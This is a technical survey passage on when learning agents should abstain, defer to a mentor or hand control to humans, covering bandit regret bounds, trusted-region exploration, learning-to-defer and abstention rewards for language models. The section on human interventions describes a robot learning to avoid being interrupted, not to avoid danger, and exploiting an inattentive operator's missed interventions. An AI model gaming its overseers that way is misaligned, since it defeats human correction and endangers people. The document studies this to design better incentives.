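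In one version of the problem, abstaining adds a fixed regret c. Suppose an arm's mean reward is Δ below the best arm's, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Without abstention, a good algorithm needs about 2 ln T/Δ² pulls to rule the arm out over T rounds, and each pull adds an average regret of Δ. With abstention, the algorithm can abstain on a pull and incur regret c instead. If Δ = 5 and c = 1, learning about that arm adds about a fifth as much regret.

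Yang and colleagues' algorithm abstains when it is confident that the arm it has picked is at least c worse than another. It also abstains in any round t where √(K/t) is at least c. With ten arms and c = 0.1, it therefore abstains in the first 1,000 rounds, but still learns from each one. They prove that its regret matches the theoretical minimum in the long run and, up to a constant factor, in the worst case. For their second version of the problem, where abstaining gives a fixed reward as in the running example, they show how to convert any algorithm that is optimal without abstention into one that is optimal with it.

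Yang and colleagues remark that if the agent saw nothing after abstaining, it would in effect skip the round, incur a penalty and learn nothing. That argument works because every round offers the same arms. When inputs differ between rounds, abstaining without feedback can still be right, because a safe input may follow a dangerous one.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, show how valuable the feedback can be. Their forecaster receives yes-or-no predictions from several experts and weights them by past accuracy. A wrong answer adds a loss of 1, abstaining adds a loss of c, and the forecaster sees the true label either way. If a share q of the weight favours the majority answer, the forecaster abstains with probability 2(1 − q). For example, it abstains 20% of the time when q is 90%, and always when the weight is evenly split. As long as c is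 below one half by a fixed margin, its regret stays under a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T, whereas typical bounds without abstention grow like √T. The forecaster abstains most when the experts disagree, which is when a guess would have an expected loss of about one half. The loss it avoids this way offsets the mistakes it makes while learning which experts are accurate.

*Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sees only the reward of the action it takes and always receives zero reward when it abstains. The proposed algorithm uses advance knowledge of the abstention reward. Its reward bounds can be much better than those of EXP4, a classical algorithm for learning from expert advice.

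Yang and colleagues assume Gaussian rewards, so a single reward can be arbitrarily bad. But the expected loss from trying every arm once is finite, because each arm's mean is finite.

### Losses without a lower limit

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove that protection. In each round, their agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The agent then either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or acts by following a policy it learned beforehand. Acting has a mean reward of at most 1 and may lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy reward if it acts, and learns nothing about acting if it abstains.

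Two assumptions make learning possible. Acting has a positive mean reward at one known point, the origin, which stands for the conditions the policy was trained for. The mean reward r(x) also changes gradually:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. Together, these assumptions mean that acting at distance d from the origin loses less than Ld on average. With L = 1, an input at distance 3 can't have a mean loss above 3, but one at distance 1,000 might lose almost 1,000.

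Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and the inputs have an infinite mean distance from the origin. The Cauchy distribution has this property because its tails are so heavy. If the agent always acts in the first round, its expected regret is at least

E[0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖)] = L E‖x₁‖ − 1 = ∞.

Regret in later rounds can't be negative, so the agent's later actions can't offset this. The same argument applies to an agent that acts with a fixed probability, or that waits a fixed number of rounds before acting, regardless of the input. The theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian inputs, because the mean distance is then finite.

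They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. Acting might always earn 1, or it might always lose LT − 1. Both possibilities satisfy the assumptions, and only acting can distinguish them. Let each have probability one half. If the agent ever acts, its first attempt costs (LT − 1)/2 on average. If it never acts, it forgoes T/2 on average. Either way, its regret grows in proportion to T. (The last line of the published proof multiplies these amounts by the smaller of two probabilities, which could be zero. The step is unnecessary, because a weighted average of two amounts is never below the smaller one.)

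In this second proof, the inputs move further from the origin as T grows. If the inputs instead come from a fixed distribution, a large enough region around the origin contains almost all of them, which makes a positive result possible.

### Acting inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, called the trusted region, and covers it with n-dimensional cubes, called bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
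2. If an input falls outside these bins, the agent abstains.
3. If it falls in a bin where the agent has acted k times, with average reward μ̂, the agent abstains if μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0. Here γ(k) is a margin for sampling error that shrinks like 1/√k and is infinite when k = 0.
4. Otherwise it acts and updates the bin's average.

Two inputs in the same bin are at most √n·w apart, so the last term in step 3 allows for differences within the bin. If the sum is negative and the sampling error is within its margin, acting has a negative mean for every input in the bin. The sampling errors stay within their margins in all bins at once with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Once a bin fails the test, the agent abstains there permanently because it collects no more data in that bin.

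A remaining bin can be informative without being safe, although Liaw and Plaut label these bins "Informative/Safe" on their conference poster. The agent acts on the first input in every bin with no evidence about that bin, and keeps acting there until it has proof of harm. For one-dimensional inputs with T = 500,000, L = 1 and a noise level of 1, the usual constant gives a margin of about 10.3/√k. The agent then closes a bin after 2 attempts if its average reward is −10, after 5 if it is −5, and after 110 if it is −1.

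The running example shows how slow this can be. Subtracting the fallback of 2 from each reward and dividing by 8 makes abstaining worth 0, success 1 and failure −6.5. In a bin where acting fails 20% of the time, the mean is −0.5, so the agent should abstain. If we treat the randomness of failure as noise with a level of 3.75 (half the gap between success and failure), closing the bin takes about 6,300 attempts, of which about 1,260 fail. But there are about 2,100 bins. If the inputs were spread evenly, each bin would receive only about 240, too few to close this one, and the agent would keep acting in it to the end.

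The method's objective is expected regret, although it is labeled risk-sensitive in the paper's subtitle. The agent estimates only mean rewards and uses no risk measure such as CVaR. It is cautious because losses could be unlimited. If the expected loss from acting could never exceed 1, the agent could safely try any input once, and the trusted region would serve no purpose.

It also allows larger losses over longer horizons. With L = 1, the trusted region allows a mean loss of about 7 per attempt over 1,000 rounds, and about 14 over a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a mistake in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. The model therefore fits recoverable losses, such as a trader's, better than permanent ones, such as a patient's death.

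### What the regret bound implies

The expected regret is at most of the order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise level. The first term covers the trusted region. It balances the cost of testing bins against the cost of making them too coarse:

- Bins of width w number about w^(−n). The most expensive ones to close have a mean about w below zero. Each takes about 1/w² attempts at a loss of w, so testing them all costs about w^(−(n+1)).
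- Bins with means closer to zero may never close. They cost up to about w per round, or wT in total.

The two costs are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and each is then T^((n+1)/(n+2)).

For n = 1, this is T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. For n = 10, it is T^(11/12), or about 316,000, which is 0.32 per round. These figures leave out the logarithms, which greatly increase the bound. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, because acting never earns more than 1 on average. With the logarithms included but constants ignored, the first term drops below T after about 24 million rounds for n = 1 and about 10³⁹⁰ rounds for n = 10. Real performance may be much better than the upper bound, but with ten-dimensional inputs the theorem gives no useful guarantee over any practical horizon.

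The second term counts the inputs outside the trusted region, where the agent forgoes at most 1 each time it abstains. For Gaussian inputs, this term vanishes as T grows. For Cauchy inputs in one dimension, its share of T shrinks only as 1/ln T. At T = 500,000, about 4.9% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the region, and halving that share would require squaring the number of rounds. A designer who knows the tails are heavy can enlarge the region to a radius of T^c for some small c, but the agent may then lose up to about L·T^c in one attempt.

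Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, repeating each setting ten times. They compared their algorithm with always acting, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also uses bins but explores without regard to distance. Both learning algorithms did well when the reward for acting was always 1, and when the inputs were Gaussian. Their results differed only when the inputs were Cauchy and the reward was 1 − |x|. The largest of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically several hundred thousand, so acting on it once can lose about as much reward as a perfect agent could gain in the whole run. Lipschitz UCB1 had enormous regret in this setting. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm never acted beyond a distance of about 13, and it learned where acting was better than abstaining.

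These simulations satisfied all the theorem's assumptions, and Liaw and Plaut present them as illustrations rather than a rigorous test. In practice, a designer would have to supply L and σ. If the true L is ten times the assumed value, losses inside the trusted region can be ten times as large as intended.

### Learning from earlier decisions

An agent doesn't have to run risky experiments if it can learn from existing data. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use records of past treatments to learn a rule that either assigns a person one of two treatments or abstains. Each record gives a person's characteristics, which treatment they received, and an outcome between 0 and 1.

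No record shows what the other treatment would have done, so the method reweights the records it has. If people with certain characteristics had a 20% chance of receiving a treatment, each one who received it counts five times, to stand in for four similar people who did not. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. It splits the records in half. On the first half, it finds the rule with the best estimated average outcome in some class, such as decision trees of depth three.
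2. It keeps every rule in the class that does nearly as well, within a margin for sampling error.
3. It changes each of these rules so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the second half of the records, it picks the changed rule with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the best rule treats everyone over 60, and a rule that treats everyone over 65 does almost as well. The rule with abstention treats people over 65, doesn't treat people under 60, and abstains for those in between.

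The reward for abstaining is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p. If the treatments work 60% and 50% of the time and p = 0.1, the expected reward for abstaining is 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65, which is higher than for either treatment. In general, abstaining is better when the treatments' success rates differ by less than 2p. The learner has to estimate this expected reward from the records, whereas an ordinary fallback has a known reward.

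With N records, the regret per person is at most of the order

[d ln(N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / (pNκ²),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is, and κ is a lower limit on everyone's chance of having received each treatment. Regret therefore falls like 1/N. Without a bonus, and with a coin toss whenever the rule abstains, it falls only like 1/√N. For 10,000 records and p = 0.1, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01. Leaving out the other factors, the faster rate helps only if p is above 1/√N, which is 0.01 here.

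This comparison favours the learner, because it receives the bonus for abstaining and the best rule it competes with cannot abstain. Regret can even be negative. The faster rate applies in practice if abstaining brings a real benefit of at least p, as when a case is referred to a doctor who does better than a coin toss by at least that much. The slower rate is the relevant one if p reflects no actual benefit.

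Sawarni and colleagues also interpret the bonus as a way to account for outcomes that may have shifted by up to s, in 1-Wasserstein distance, since the data were collected. In the worst case, a fixed choice of treatment loses s, while a random choice loses only s/2. Planning for this worst case gives the same rule as setting p = s/2.

They also use abstention to improve on an existing policy. Their procedure learns a rule for each of several bonuses for abstaining and uses the baseline policy's choice wherever the rule abstains. It then tests the resulting policies on fresh data, from the smallest bonus to the largest, and adopts the first whose improvement is statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. A larger bonus usually means more abstention, so the new policy stays closer to the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the procedure adopted a policy worse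 than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, including earlier methods for safe improvement. With 500 or fewer, testing only the best rule worked better.

Missing feedback still limits the method. If earlier doctors never gave one treatment to some group, κ is zero and the bound is infinite. An agent that always abstained for that group would leave the same gap in its records. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It can estimate unknown treatment probabilities. The additional regret depends on the error in those probabilities multiplied by the error in the predicted outcomes, so it is small if either estimate is accurate enough.

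### Asking a mentor

An agent can also defer to a mentor and learn from the mentor's choices. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each round by the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent maximises the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through every round. This is demanding, since a 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance overall. The agent never sees the probabilities, but when it asks for help, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input, with a difference of at most L times the distance between the inputs.

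Even so, they prove that an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one doesn't help the agent choose in other sections. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average. But if the agent has asked in only 1,000 sections, it guesses wrong about 450,000 times in a million rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

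The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The later algorithm, by Plaut and colleagues, learns to imitate the mentor by asking at random times and giving less weight to candidate policies that predicted the wrong action. Before following a proposed action, the agent also looks for a nearby input where the mentor took that same action, and it asks the mentor if there is none within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). The action has to match because seeing a driver brake in a similar situation doesn't show that accelerating would be safe.

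Up to logarithmic factors, the agent disagrees with the mentor in about T^(1/(2n+2)) rounds. The familiarity check limits the added risk in each of these rounds to L·T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a total added risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. The table shows the rates for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, 2024 algorithm | 100,000 | 720,000 |
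| Questions, 2025 algorithm | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Total added risk, 2024 algorithm | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Total added risk, 2025 algorithm | 0.03 | 0.53 |

For n = 1, the later algorithm asks roughly a third as often but has about three times the added risk. For n = 10, it still asks in more than half of all rounds. The full bound on the number of questions also includes the nth power of the greatest distance between inputs, which makes the bound even worse in high dimensions.

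The 2025 paper also covers tasks where actions change later states, including traps from which the agent can't return. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting state, so if the agent falls into a trap, all the reward the mentor goes on to collect counts against it. Some earlier work evaluates the agent only on the states it reaches itself, so a trapped agent counts as successful if no action could help it any more. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that leaves the mentor's path loses at most about T in total reward, so the regret is at most about T times the added risk, or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is also the rate for the number of questions.

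The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless. It also requires knowing the exact distances between states, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Comparing the assumptions

The guarantees differ mainly in how each method makes up for the missing feedback and in how bad a single mistake can be.

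| | Yang and colleagues | Liaw and Plaut | Sawarni and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of abstaining | Fixed regret or fixed reward | Reward of 0 | Average of both treatments plus p | The mentor's action |
| Source of feedback | The arm's result, even after abstaining | Only the agent's own attempts | Records of earlier decisions | The mentor's action, but no rewards |
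| Worst single mistake | Finite mean loss | Unlimited mean loss | Loss of 1 | Loss of all later reward |
| Link between cases | Same arms every round | Similar inputs have similar rewards | Class of rules of limited complexity | Mentor's action nearly as good in similar states |
| Known in advance | Value of abstaining | A safe point, L, noise level | κ, p, class of rules | Class of mentor policies, distances between states |
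| Regret, ignoring logarithms | Matches the theoretical minimum | T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus a term for distant inputs | 1/(pN) per person | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with as many questions |

None of these methods learns a return distribution or applies a risk measure to rewards. Adding CVaR to Liaw and Plaut's method would mean averaging only the worst results in each bin instead of all of them. At α = 0.1, only about one attempt in ten would count toward that average. In the gamble with a 5% chance of losing 50, half of those results would be failures, so the agent would have to suffer the losses it is trying to avoid to measure them.

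## Handing control to a human or a backup policy

An agent that stops ends its task and receives a known reward, but when it defers, the task often continues under another controller, which may be a person or a simpler program. That controller takes effort to call, makes errors, and may hand control back with the task in a different state. The abstention reward then varies from state to state, and the agent has to estimate it.

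### The value of deferring

Suppose the other controller takes over in state s, acts for N steps and returns control in state S_N. With c for the cost of the handover, the value of deferring is

D(s) = −c + E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_N + γᴺV(S_N)],

where the rewards come from the other controller's actions. V is the value of having control back, including the option to defer again:

V(s) = max{ D(s), max over u of E[R + γV(S′)] }.

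If control never returns, the last term of D drops out. If the handover ends the task for a known reward, D is that reward minus c, as with terminal abstention.

An expert that is only slightly better than the agent can be worth calling early in a task but not late in it. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of failing at each step and the expert has a 1% chance. Failing ends the task with a reward of -50, finishing gives a reward of 10, and calling the expert for the rest of the task reduces the reward by 3. Ignoring discounting, the expert's advantage before that reduction is 60 times the difference between its chance of finishing and the agent's.

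| Steps left | Agent finishes | Expert finishes | Gain before the cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 0.6 |

Calling the expert is worthwhile when six or more steps remain. If the expert returned control after every step and each call still carried a penalty of 3, no call would be worthwhile, because one step of expert control adds at most 0.6.

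A call for help can also come too late for anyone to fix the situation. The simulated truck of Hoel and colleagues drives at up to 15 m/s and brakes at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs at least 37.5 metres to stop from full speed. If a truck at full speed is closer to the intersection than that when the backup policy takes over, the policy can't stop it at the line.

Risk aversion can also reduce deferral here, because an expert's results are uncertain, unlike those of a guaranteed fallback. Suppose the agent gains 10 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise, while the expert, after the penalty for calling, gains 10 with probability 98% and loses 50 otherwise. The expert has the higher mean, 8.8 against 8, but at α = 0.1 the agent has the higher CVaR, 0 against −2, so a cautious designer would defer less.

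### Deferring now or one step later

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) base the decision to call an expert on how much value would be lost by waiting. Their agent follows a fixed treatment policy and can call the expert for one step at a time. It compares the value of calling now with the value of keeping control for one more step, and both values account for possible later calls. In the ten-step example above, where a call instead lasts for the rest of the task, calling now is worth 1.26, calling one step later 0.77 and never calling −0.98.

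Their method estimates the comparison from past records:

1. For each time step, it estimates how likely each change of state is, and how uncertain those estimates are.
2. It draws K complete models of the environment from the range that the records allow.
3. Working back from the last step, it calculates in each model whether one step under the expert, minus c, beats one step under the agent.
4. The agent defers if the share of models in which the expert wins exceeds a threshold τ.

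This threshold has the same weakness as the error threshold. It depends on how often deferring is better, not on how much better it is. If deferring gains 20 in 30% of the models and loses 1 in the rest, the average gain is 5.3, but an agent with τ = 0.5 still keeps control.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial task, a diabetes simulator in which one patient's characteristics gradually changed into another's, and records of 32,960 HIV patients. They used the HIV records in two studies, the first on when to switch to a second-line therapy and the second on when to switch to a therapy designed for a different viral subtype. The table shows the average value achieved, excluding the penalty for deferring, with the deferral rate in brackets.

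| Policy | Artificial task | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Deferral by long-term value | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| Deferral by immediate reward | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |

Considering future rewards when deciding whether to hand over control helped most when harm was delayed. In the artificial task, the agent's policy led from states that still looked harmless to one with a reward of −5. In the diabetes simulator, where a dose takes effect quickly, using only immediate reward worked almost as well.

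Joshi and colleagues attribute the advantage over the expert to early deferral. But an expert who is always in control already acts as early as possible, so the advantage must come from states where the agent's policy is better than the expert's. In the first HIV study, the difference from the expert is within the margin of error.

Step 2 was important with real records. When the method used a single model instead of many, its value in the first HIV study fell from 14.79 to 9.31, but hardly changed in the artificial task. No person took control in any of these tests. A learned policy stood in for the clinician in the diabetes simulator, and a standard therapy for the expert in the HIV studies.

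### Deferral as a learned action

The agent can also learn when to defer while it learns the task. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) do this for single predictions in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They add "defer" to the list of labels and train one model on examples of the expert's decisions. With enough data, the best such model defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most probable label.

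A poorly chosen training loss can make a system pick the wrong expert, and more data doesn't correct the mistake. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses an expert and decides whether to request extra information for that expert. Suppose the first expert's total cost is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without the information. One natural training loss multiplies together a loss for each of the two choices, which scores the experts at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, where lower is better. The system then picks the second expert, because the 0.90 raises the first expert's score even though the system would never request the information for that expert.

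In a sequential task, a deferral action fits into ordinary value iteration. Joshi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind that handed over permanently. It achieved 3.04 on the artificial task while deferring about as often as their own method. In the diabetes simulator, it never deferred and did no better than the agent alone. The deferring agent also had no information about the expert's policy, and therefore no good way to estimate D(s), so these results don't isolate the effect of permanent handover.

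### Switching to a backup when uncertainty is high

Hoel and colleagues use a simpler rule for their trucks, in which the agent hands over control whenever an uncertainty estimate exceeds a limit. The trucks make a new decision every second, so the agent regains control once its estimates fall below the limit.

Hoel and colleagues compared this rule with training the agent to be cautious. The table shows results in dense traffic for an agent with a single IQN. The limit applies to the standard deviation of the estimated return.

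| Method | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean, no backup | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Train on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Train on CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Backup above a limit of 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Backup above a limit of 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Backup above a limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

The backup with a limit of 2.0 had the same collision rate as the most cautious training and crossed about six seconds sooner. A designer can also change the limit after training, whereas each α requires a new training run. Lowering α in a finished agent doesn't work reliably, because the return distributions are still based on the agent taking risks later.

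Cautious training has an advantage when no safe backup exists, and it can prevent the need for one. In sparse traffic, training at α = 0.5 reduced collisions from 10.8% to 0.1%. The truck learned to approach the blind area slowly enough to stop if a car appeared, which increased the crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

A doctor's response to an uncertain recommendation should depend on why it is uncertain. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, apply a quantile method to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their agent recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for successive four-hour periods, choosing among 25 actions in 752 patient states. It reports aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the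 doctor should give the recommendation little weight. High aleatoric uncertainty means that the patient's course is hard to predict.

Festor and colleagues first checked the two estimates in small grid worlds. When they withheld nearly all the data about one cell, the epistemic estimate there rose. When they added wind that could push the agent off a cliff, the aleatoric estimate rose in the cells where the wind mattered most. In the hospital records, epistemic uncertainty was highest in rarely visited states. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors could concentrate on the patients with the highest uncertainty estimates and leave the others to the program. They did not test this handover, and it would be unsafe if the program reported low uncertainty when it was wrong, as some networks did in the audit of learned return distributions.

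High aleatoric uncertainty alone is a poor reason to defer, because the doctor faces the same randomness. Deferring helps only if the doctor has better information or would choose a better treatment. A rule that defers only when epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold can miss such cases. In one diabetes example from Joshi and colleagues, the agent deferred even though epistemic uncertainty made up only 1% of the total variance, because the expert would act differently. Comparing D(s) with the value of keeping control accounts for this.

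### When the human decides to take over

In many robot systems, a person watches and takes control when something seems to be going wrong. The robot can learn from these interventions, but people don't time them consistently. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

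GAINS learns a return distribution that includes these interventions. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and −1 just before each intervention. In simulation, it also receives −1 for a safety violation, such as leaving the workspace. If an operator interrupts the same movement only half the time, the distribution can represent the interrupted and uninterrupted outcomes separately. The robot samples several possible actions, averages the lowest 50% or 70% of each action's quantiles, and takes the action with the highest average. This makes intervention less likely, but the operator still decides whether to take over.

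Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In the simulated box-arranging task, it reached a success rate of 94%, higher than all four competing methods, with no safety violations at the end of training. When they removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot averaged 28 more violations during training. On the real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, the success rate passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes of training.

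These results support using the lower tail, but each is an average over only three training runs, and the real-world success rate covers just the latest ten episodes of each run. Raising the Huber cut-off in the training loss to 10, the size of the success reward, mattered more than choosing actions cautiously, since success fell by 30.7% without it. The higher cut-off also means the outputs aren't strict quantiles. In simulation, people chose when to intervene, but trained policies carried out the corrections. For the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest lead, those policies had been trained with GAINS, which may have favoured it.

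A robot can also learn to avoid intervention instead of danger. RLIF, an earlier method, uses interventions as its only feedback. On a cabinet-opening task, Zhang and colleagues found that RLIF did well for the first 3,000 steps and then got rapidly worse, because the robot had learned mainly to avoid being interrupted. When they added a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, the decline didn't occur. This evidence comes from one task and shows only that the robot needs an incentive to complete the task.

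The remedy doesn't stop a robot from exploiting an inattentive operator. Suppose a dangerous shortcut saves 0.5 in time penalties, and the operator notices it only 20% of the time. If the intervention penalty is 1, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the robot takes the shortcut unless the penalty for accidents is high enough. Raising the intervention penalty to 3 would deter it, but would also discourage safe actions that nervous operators tend to interrupt. A designer could instead have reviewers inspect a random sample of episodes and penalise danger whether or not anyone intervened, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

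### Tired and overloaded experts

Each call may also make the expert less useful for the next one. Suppose an agent faces ten routine cases and then ten hard ones. It is right on 85% of the routine cases and 60% of the hard ones, while the expert is right on 95% of the first ten calls and 80% of later ones. An agent that calls whenever the expert is more accurate will call every time, for an expected 17.5 correct decisions out of 20. Calling the expert only for the hard cases raises that to 18, with half as many calls.

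*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the expert's cumulative workload part of the state. Each deferral adds to the workload, which changes the expert's later accuracy, so the agent can learn to defer sparingly. Training also penalises the agent for deferring too often or too rarely. For example, with bounds of 55% and 65% on the deferral rate, the agent decides about 40% of cases itself.

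A human expert's accuracy can also change with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues train a network that uses the current case, its position in the session, and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known result to decide whether to defer.

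Mou and colleagues tested the method on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as that of three real annotators had. Compared with a method that ignored time, it raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator whose accuracy fell most, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points for the other two. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could not be distinguished from chance. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, the system's average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a case with a given condition above one without it, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The X-ray result probably overstates the practical benefit, because they exaggerated the radiologist's decline in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

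Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, accuracy in the image test fell by at most 0.36 points. A timetable may therefore work nearly as well as monitoring for an expert who declines in a regular pattern. It would also avoid keeping a record of each worker's errors. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such records.

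Once the agent stops calling a tired expert, it stops learning whether the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional calls to check, but didn't test them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the agent learns to correct an expert's predictable errors. For example, a weather model that always forecasts too high becomes useful once the agent learns to subtract the bias, but the model's early errors may discourage the agent from paying for more forecasts. The paper's algorithm therefore gives a bonus to experts whose corrected value is still uncertain. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers uncorrected. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the corrections. The method also assumes that asking the expert doesn't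 change the outcome, so it doesn't apply when the expert takes control.

When a doctor normally makes the decision, the program's interventions add to the workload. Doctors who see too many computer alerts start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), which concerns antibiotic prescriptions, defines the reward for deferring as the reward of the doctor's recorded choice plus a bonus λ. The program therefore intervenes only when its expected reward exceeds the doctor's by more than λ. If the doctor's usual choice for some group of patients is worth 0.8 and the program's is worth 0.85, a bonus of 0.1 makes the program defer, because the gain is only 0.05. Since the reward uses the doctor's recorded choice, the method needs no separate model of how doctors prescribe.

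### Thresholds that don't transfer

A limit on uncertainty may stop working when the task changes. Hoel and colleagues set their limits in units of return, so doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation, and the truck will hand over too often unless the designer doubles the limit too. The limit on disagreement also depends on the ensemble. With too few networks, or with random starting functions that differ too little, the networks agree even in unfamiliar traffic, and a limit of 2 no longer prevents collisions. A designer who changes the rewards or the ensemble has to set the limits again, using situations outside the training data.

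GAINS needed different settings even within one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues averaged the lowest 50% of quantiles for two simulated tasks and the lowest 70% for the other two. In the box task, averaging the lowest 90% kept success below 80%. In a cube-pickup task, averaging only the lowest 10% slowed learning, but the final success rate was about the same for every setting from 10% to 70%. The method therefore tolerates a fairly wide range of settings, but users still have to find that range for each task.

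A changing environment can make a deferral rule useless even if the threshold stays the same. When Joshi and colleagues assumed that the environment behaved the same way at every time step, their agent deferred on every step of the artificial task and the diabetes simulator, and did about as well as the expert alone. Estimating each time step separately cut deferrals to 51% and 40%, respectively, and raised the value achieved. This takes more data because each record helps to estimate only its own time step. The records must also come from the place where the agent will work.

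The expert may also change. Mou and colleagues temporarily lowered one simulated annotator's accuracy in a way that hadn't occurred in training. When the drop was 15 percentage points, feedback on the annotator's recent answers raised the system's accuracy by 0.58 points, a larger gain than when the annotator followed the usual pattern.

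## Training language models to abstain through rewards

A designer can train a language model to abstain by rewarding it for saying "I don't know". This training changes the model, whereas a probe monitors a finished model and stops its responses. During training, the model responds to many questions, and a grader (often another language model) marks each response as right, wrong or abstaining. Training then makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely.

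### How three rewards set the threshold

Many training schemes use only two rewards, such as +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Abstaining then earns no more than a wrong answer, so a guess can't do worse. A third reward changes this. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, the formula for a single decision gives an error threshold of

1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should abstain when its probability of error exceeds 50%. A threshold of 10% requires λ = 9, and a threshold of 1% requires λ = 99. The designer can also change the reward for abstaining. If right and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. The model always maximises its mean reward, so the reward values alone determine the threshold.

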